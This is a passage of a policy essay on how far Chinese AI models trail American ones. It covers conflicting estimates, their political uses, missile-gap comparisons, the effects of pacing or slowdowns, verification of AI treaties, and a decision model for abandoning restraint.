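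All of these comparisons use released models, and companies often finish a model well before they release it. In a forum discussion from the spring of 2026, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one participant put the gap at under two months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, had scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. Another participant replied that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally by February, while Moonshot had probably released Kimi K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it. He put the true gap at about six months.

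The second participant makes a good point, but his figure is a guess. If an American company holds back a finished model for four months and a Chinese company publishes at once, comparing release dates will understate the gap by four months. Chinese companies may hold models back too, and outsiders know much less about what they have. Released models matter most for judging what customers or criminals can use, while unreleased models matter most for judging which country will have the next advance.

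### Why the current figures disagree

The other well-known estimates are percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead as of March, Caixin Global (2026) reported. Bloomberg's research arm found that Chinese models trailed by 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to the news article *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reports that the gap had fallen to about 3 percent by early October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

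Percentage differences on Epoch AI's index mean little because its zero point is arbitrary. SCSP gives scores on the index of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's score is only 3 percent lower, but that difference can correspond to a gap of several months. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126, which is only 23 percent below Claude Fable 5, one of the best models of 2026.

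On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". The day before, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) had described the reasons for pessimism, based on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. On 19 November, a new American rule had also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centers abroad. Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to those chips entirely.

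A week later EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that, according to one index, Moonshot's newest model had matched an American one within 93 days. On Artificial Analysis's index, the model was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models. Within eight days, readers could learn that China was three months behind and that it might soon be nine months behind, and both could be true.

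| Source | Date | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insikt Group, part of the security company Recorded Future | May 2025 | 3 to 6 months | The lag of Chinese models |
| Epoch AI | Models to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Average lag since 2023 on a combined index |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Lead of the best American model |
| CAISI | May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 in five fields |
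| CAISI | July 2026 | About 6 months (4 in cybersecurity) | GLM-5.2 in four fields |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June and October 2026 | 6%, then about 3% | Shortfall in benchmark performance |
| Zhang Yaqin | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months | An expert's judgment |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Up to 9 months | A forecast |

*In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reported in September that Western experts generally put the United States around six months ahead, which is probably the most defensible summary. That estimate agrees with CAISI's July result and Epoch AI's average, and no evidence since then clearly contradicts it. The gap may be larger if unreleased models count, or in the work that companies and governments care about most, since Chinese models have done worst on new and difficult tasks such as breaking into networks. None of these figures measures what would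 happen if American companies slowed down, which *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) considers more important.

### What people have used the estimates for

People who want faster American development have usually stressed how close China is. Schmidt's commission used the prospect of losing the lead to argue for much higher federal spending on AI research, and the 2024 call for a new Manhattan Project rested on the claim that China was racing too.

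Both sides of the debate over AI regulation have cited estimates of China's progress. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that DeepSeek showed that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and asked for protection from state AI laws. That June David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that China was perhaps three to six months behind, the same range Insikt had published a month earlier, and warned that too much regulation could give China the advantage. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding had cited a wide gap to argue that the United States could regulate AI without falling behind.

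A short lead over China makes any delay riskier, which gives the argument against regulation some force. But the argument assumes that the regulation would delay companies by months, and an estimate of the gap doesn't show that it would. A law that requires companies to publish their safety plans may delay them very little. Someone who opposes such a law because China is six months behind still has to show how much of the six months it would use up.

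People have drawn the same conclusion about export controls from opposite estimates of Chinese progress. When R1 appeared, Amodei argued that it made chip controls more important because computing power would decide who led next. In July 2026, with the gap apparently narrowing, Anthropic again asked for tighter controls and blamed distillation for China's progress, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). If the gap had widened, supporters could have said that the controls were working. Opponents can likewise call the controls useless when China catches up and unnecessary when it falls behind.

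Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in the answer, as the Air Force did. It has accused four of them of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers. SCSP counts at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts, but notes that these are Anthropic's own allegations and that nobody has independently verified them. SCSP also accepts that benchmarks can't show how much of the gains came from distillation and how much from China's own engineering. The delay to GLM-5.5 is some evidence that distillation mattered, though the company had a reason to blame others for its missed deadline.

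The estimates seem to have affected the arguments for export controls more than the decision to impose them. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, when Chinese models were well behind. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said the country should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. A government with that aim will want controls whatever the size of the gap. In July 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow 2026) described American policy as at a crossroads because of China's advances. Four months later, the government extended the controls to data centers abroad.

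### A new missile gap?

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is among those who have compared the alarm about Chinese AI with the missile gap. In both cases, organizations that would gain from a large program are among the main sources of warnings, and politicians pick the most useful figure from a range of estimates. The claim that China is racing to AGI, like the Air Force's view that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, is a belief about intentions and is hard to settle with facts.

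The strongest reply is that Americans can test a Chinese open-weight model directly, which they could not do with a Soviet missile. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers. It reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup, then gave the model tests that Z.ai had never seen. CAISI corrected Z.ai's claim about GLM-5.2 in 22 days, whereas the belief in a missile gap lasted four years because nobody could show that the missiles did not exist. A bluff like Khrushchev's would not last long under these conditions, at least for an open-weight model.

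The errors are also much smaller. Published estimates of the AI gap differ by a factor of four or five, and SPAR found a nearly fivefold range between different measures of the same models, whereas the forecast of Soviet missiles for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. In 1960 many Americans believed their country was about to fall behind, but CAISI and Epoch AI both find the United States ahead.

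Downloadable models give outsiders only a partial view of Chinese AI progress, however. When the British and American testers published their study of Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. Because of the hosting arrangements, the testers could run only a few tests and had to estimate the model's overall cybersecurity ability from one benchmark. Some Chinese models, including Qwen3-Max, have been available only through their developer's own service. Even released weights contain no information about any better model the company has kept private, or about how many chips it has for training the next one.

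Testing Chinese models works much better against exaggerated claims about today's models than against exaggerated forecasts. In 1956, U-2 photographs corrected the count of Soviet bombers but not the forecast of future numbers. Similarly, a test of GLM-5.2 can show that it resembles an American model from the previous December, but not whether the new chip rule will leave Z.ai nine months behind or whether the Chinese government will fund a much larger effort.

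## Judging a rival's AI progress while holding back one's own

In late 2026 Western experts estimated that the best American AI models were around six months ahead of the best Chinese ones. That estimate describes the gap while American companies are still advancing. A government considering restraint also needs to know how far China would get if American companies slowed down, which benchmark scores don't directly measure.

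Many people in the AI industry want the option to slow down. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing", or deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI advances.

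### How far the rival would get

On 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer proposed dividing China's AI capability into two parts. One is homegrown and comes from China's own chips, researchers and data. The other comes from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers, and the help that American models give Chinese engineers. If American models stopped improving, Chinese companies would have nothing better to distill from, so some of their progress would slow too. The two writers single out distillation because it plausibly matters a lot and is relatively easy to reduce.

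In its proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

A simple model connects these figures. Measure progress in months of American work at full speed. Let *G* be the American lead, *h* the homegrown share of Chinese progress, and *s* the speed the United States keeps, as a fraction of full speed. Assume that China now advances as fast as the United States, and that the derived part of its progress slows in step with American progress. China's speed is then *h* + (1 − *h*)*s*. That exceeds the American speed by *h*(1 − *s*), so the number of months China needs to catch up is

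*G* / (*h*(1 − *s*))

With a lead of six months, the results vary widely:

| Homegrown share of Chinese progress | Months to catch up if the US halts | Months to catch up if the US halves its speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | 12 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| A quarter | 24 | 48 |

In this model, the AI Futures Project's estimates imply that between a third and two-thirds of Chinese progress is homegrown. The model probably makes a slowdown look somewhat safer than it would be, because Chinese companies could keep distilling from American models already on the market, and the Chinese government might spend more once it saw a chance to overtake.

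The risk of theft could also be a reason to slow down. The AI Futures Project argues that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead may just give China better models to steal. If American companies used a slowdown to improve security, they could have a larger lead later.

Estimates of how much of Chinese companies' AI progress is homegrown are still mostly guesswork. Anthropic, which wants tighter export controls, has written that these companies are close only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. Even by this account, some of the progress is homegrown, because it comes from the companies' own talent.

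Better evidence may come soon. In the autumn of 2026, American companies got better at preventing distillation, and the government restricted Chinese use of advanced chips abroad. If Chinese models now fall up to nine months behind, as Ahmed forecast, the derived share was probably large. If they keep up, the share was probably small, and a slowdown would be riskier than the AI Futures Project thinks. The effects of the two changes will be hard to separate because they happened at about the same time.

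### Anthropic's six-week delay

The American company Anthropic has already held back slightly by delaying the pretraining of its next model. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, in a sequel to his September essay calling for slower AI development. According to the sequel, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

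He called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company had stopped for six weeks, the United States would have used up at most an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. But only one company delayed a training run. In the AI Futures Project's model, this delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

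Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own AI research, and Amodei proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect of these waits. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The waits would slow researchers only a little because they could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two.

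The delay was too small to show how China would respond to a real slowdown, and Chinese officials may not believe it was real. When Nixon gave up biological weapons, many Soviet officials thought he was pretending. Outside evaluators from the nonprofit METR have employee-like access to Anthropic's systems, so they might be able to confirm the delay to Americans, but people in Beijing may have less reason to trust them.

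Lifland thinks the United States can't make the risks very small by slowing down on its own, because reducing them that far would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. On this view, the exact size of the lead matters less than whether each country could check that the other was keeping an agreement.

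### What outsiders can see

Several signs of AI development are visible from outside, and most have a rough parallel in the older weapons programs.

| Sign | What it mainly shows | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Stock of computing capacity | Missile silos in satellite photographs |
| Power use | Rate of activity | Shifts at the Moscow bomber factory |
| Chip supply | Rate at which capacity can grow | Uranium for the first Soviet bomb |
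| Hiring | Size of the effort, and a little about intention | Construction workers for Soviet missile bases |
| Publications | Stock of knowledge some time ago, and a little about intention | Scientific papers from Soviet biotechnology institutes |
| Released models | The least a country can do | Bombers flown over Moscow |

Large training runs leave physical traces because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. Satellites can photograph a big data center under construction, as they can missile silos. But the same data center can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Its power use helps show whether the chips are busy, but is weak evidence of what they are doing.

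Foreign suppliers have known a lot about the chips China uses. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that more than 90 percent had been trained on Western hardware. But estimates based on exports will become less accurate as Chinese chips improve. American analysts had a similar problem in 1947, when they underestimated how much uranium the Soviet Union could mine because they relied on prewar geological surveys.

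Chip counts are also a poor guide to capability. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies with few chips can partly compensate by using them more efficiently. An analyst who looked only at spending would probably expect a much larger gap in capability than the tests show.

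Hiring and publications reveal more about what people are working on. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. It found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train their models on American models' output. The documents are good evidence that this happens, but they can't show how much of China's progress depends on it.

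Analysts can test released models directly, which makes them much better evidence than an air show, but both countries may have stronger models in private. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reported that Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu (now Z.ai), suspects the gap is widening because American companies keep so many of their best models to themselves. He too is estimating a rival's hidden models, and he has even less evidence, because American companies seldom publish the weights of their best models.

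These signs are weak evidence of whether Chinese leaders want to race. The same data centers could support a race to superintelligence or a plan to put useful AI in every factory. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, leaves open whether China chose its strategy of open models and rapid deployment or adopted it because it lacked chips.

### Could inspectors verify a slowdown?

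Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about checking limits on large training runs, arguing that with enough preparation the foreseeable problems would be no worse than those nuclear arms control has already overcome. Governments would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data and software, and to set up a limited inspection system early, with the authority to expand it quickly. The strongest nuclear inspection systems grew from weaker ones in this way. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

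The strongest nuclear verification systems have no known major failures, and they detected the few serious violations that have come to light. Under earlier systems, inspectors concentrated on the sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system.

This record is encouraging, but it includes only discovered violations. If a country had hidden a program from the strongest system, that system would still have no known failures.

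In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with limits on AI research itself. An agreement that limited only chips would not stop progress, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. An earlier study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and concludes that AI research seems harder to detect than the secret weapons programs of the past.

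The nearest parallel to secret AI research is Biopreparat, which hid weapons work in apparently civilian enterprises. Biopreparat still needed production plants, though, while a few researchers improving an algorithm may need only an ordinary office.

Scher also gives some reasons for optimism about detecting secret projects. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need to test them on more chips, which are easier to notice. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, which is few enough for intelligence agencies to watch some of them. Of the 28 ways of checking that Scher lists, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look best for finding secret projects. That fits the Soviet case, where Pasechnik revealed more than years of satellite photographs had. For companies that openly accept monitoring, Scher favors automated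 review of their code and their models' work. But if AI systems take over most research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer could report it.

Baker and Scher differ mostly in how optimistic they sound, because they are writing about different activities. Governments could probably learn to verify a limit on large training runs if they started preparing well in advance. They would be much less confident in their ability to verify a ban on research. Undetected research would also gradually weaken a limit on large training runs, by letting smaller runs produce more capable models. A treaty that covers only training might therefore be a temporary solution.

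Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, raise a different objection, which is that no test comparable to the physical measurements used by nuclear inspectors shows that an AI system will turn out to be harmful. Two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside, for example, but inspectors could identify the banned one by the neutrons its warheads gave off. The lack of such a test for AI is a serious problem for a treaty on what military AI may do, but less of one for Baker's proposal, which depends on checking how people use large numbers of chips.

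### When to stop holding back

Suppose a government has slowed its own companies and suspects that its rival is secretly racing ahead. It can respond by returning to full speed. Let *B* be the cost of doing this when there was no threat, which includes the safety work it gives up. Let *L* be the loss if the threat is real and the government does nothing, and *p* the chance that it is real. Responding then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, and waiting has an expected cost of *pL*. The government should respond when

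*p* > *B* / (*B* + *L*)

If *B* is 20 and *L* is 80, the government should respond when the threat is more than 20 percent likely. Suppose it initially estimates the probability at 30 percent, then searches for a secret program and finds none. If the search had a 90 percent chance of finding a real program, the probability falls to 4 percent and the government can keep holding back. If the search had only a 10 percent chance, the probability is still 28 percent and the government should return to full speed. Better detection can therefore make restraint reasonable even when the rival's behavior is the same.

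The rule treats *p* as a fact about the rival that the government's own choice doesn't affect, and assumes that responding to a real threat has no downside. Neither assumption is safe here. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that an American crash program could start the race it was meant to answer. The evidence he found suggested that, as of early 2025, Chinese leaders wanted to lead in AI but were mostly interested in specific uses of it.

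To allow for this, let *R* be the loss from an open race and *q* the chance that the rival races after the government responds. The expected loss from responding now is (1 − *q*)*B* + *qR*. If *R* is 40 and responding raises the chance of a race from 30 to 80 percent, the expected loss is 36 from responding and 24 from waiting. The government should wait, although it would respond under the simple rule. But if the rival was 90 percent likely to race whatever the government did, the expected loss would be 72 from waiting and 38 from responding. People who favor racing often claim that China will race anyway. Their case depends heavily on this claim about China's intentions, which outsiders can hardly check.

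The size of *L* is just as controversial. Some people believe that the first country with sufficiently powerful AI could dominate the world. If *L* is therefore 10,000 instead of 80, the government should respond to any threat more than 0.2 percent likely. Even a search with a 99 percent chance of detecting a real threat would, if it found nothing, lower the probability only from 30 percent to 0.4 percent, so almost no realistic evidence could justify restraint. Mateusz doubts that a lead in AI would bring this much power, pointing out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed. If *L* is only 20, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

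If *L* is enormous, *B* may be too. In a purely illustrative example, the AI Futures Project supposes that developing superhuman AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that careful regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. With numbers like those, an unnecessary return to full speed could be as disastrous as falling behind. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *B* to *L*, so combining a worst-case estimate of one with an ordinary estimate of the other will distort it badly.

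A government can also make waiting less dangerous by staying ready to speed up, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage of pacing. If the United States halts with a six-month lead and half of Chinese progress is homegrown, the lead shrinks by half a month every month. If officials then take three months to notice that China is gaining and three more to restart training, the United States will still be three months ahead. McNamara could have done something similar in 1961 by keeping missile factories ready instead of ordering all the missiles.

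### Better estimates

Recorded dissent helped in several older cases, though some of the dissenters were wrong. The other agencies could check the Army's figure for Bison production, but not the Air Force's belief that Soviet leaders wanted superiority. A dissent on Chinese AI would be most useful if it identified the assumption in dispute, such as how much of China's progress is homegrown.

Outside review works best when the reviewers disagree with each other. Team B's members all held hawkish views of the Soviet Union, and a panel on AI could easily repeat that mistake, because many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that compete with Chinese ones. A useful panel would also include experts who expect Chinese companies to fall behind, and would give all its members the same data.

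American officials also need to know what their own companies have. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the principles Amodei proposes for legislation, which include embedding evaluators in AI companies with access like an employee's. If such evaluators reported on unreleased models, the government would know how capable American models are, though it would still have to guess about Chinese ones.

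Analysts can write down in advance what would make them change their minds. Of the available practices, this is the easiest and the most likely to have changed the old estimates. An agreement in January 1957 to cut the bomber forecast if that summer's count fell far short would have left the agencies much less room to put off the revision. Analysts could now commit to raising their estimate of China's homegrown share if Chinese models are still within six months of the American ones in late 2027.

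In the older cases, inspectors were most useful when they knew where to look, as at Biopreparat and Iraq's suspected nuclear sites. Their findings in Iraq didn't stop the war, so a government that agrees to inspections should decide beforehand what result would satisfy it.

Asking a rival directly is a poor way to get a confession, as Western governments found when they pressed Gorbachev about biological weapons. Talking may work better for convincing a rival of one's own restraint. Fujimoto and Benz recommend confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and don't require agreed limits. For example, the United States could show Chinese experts how much of its companies' computing power goes to serving customers instead of training new models. It would have to do this without revealing algorithms, because any that leaked would help China catch up during the slowdown.
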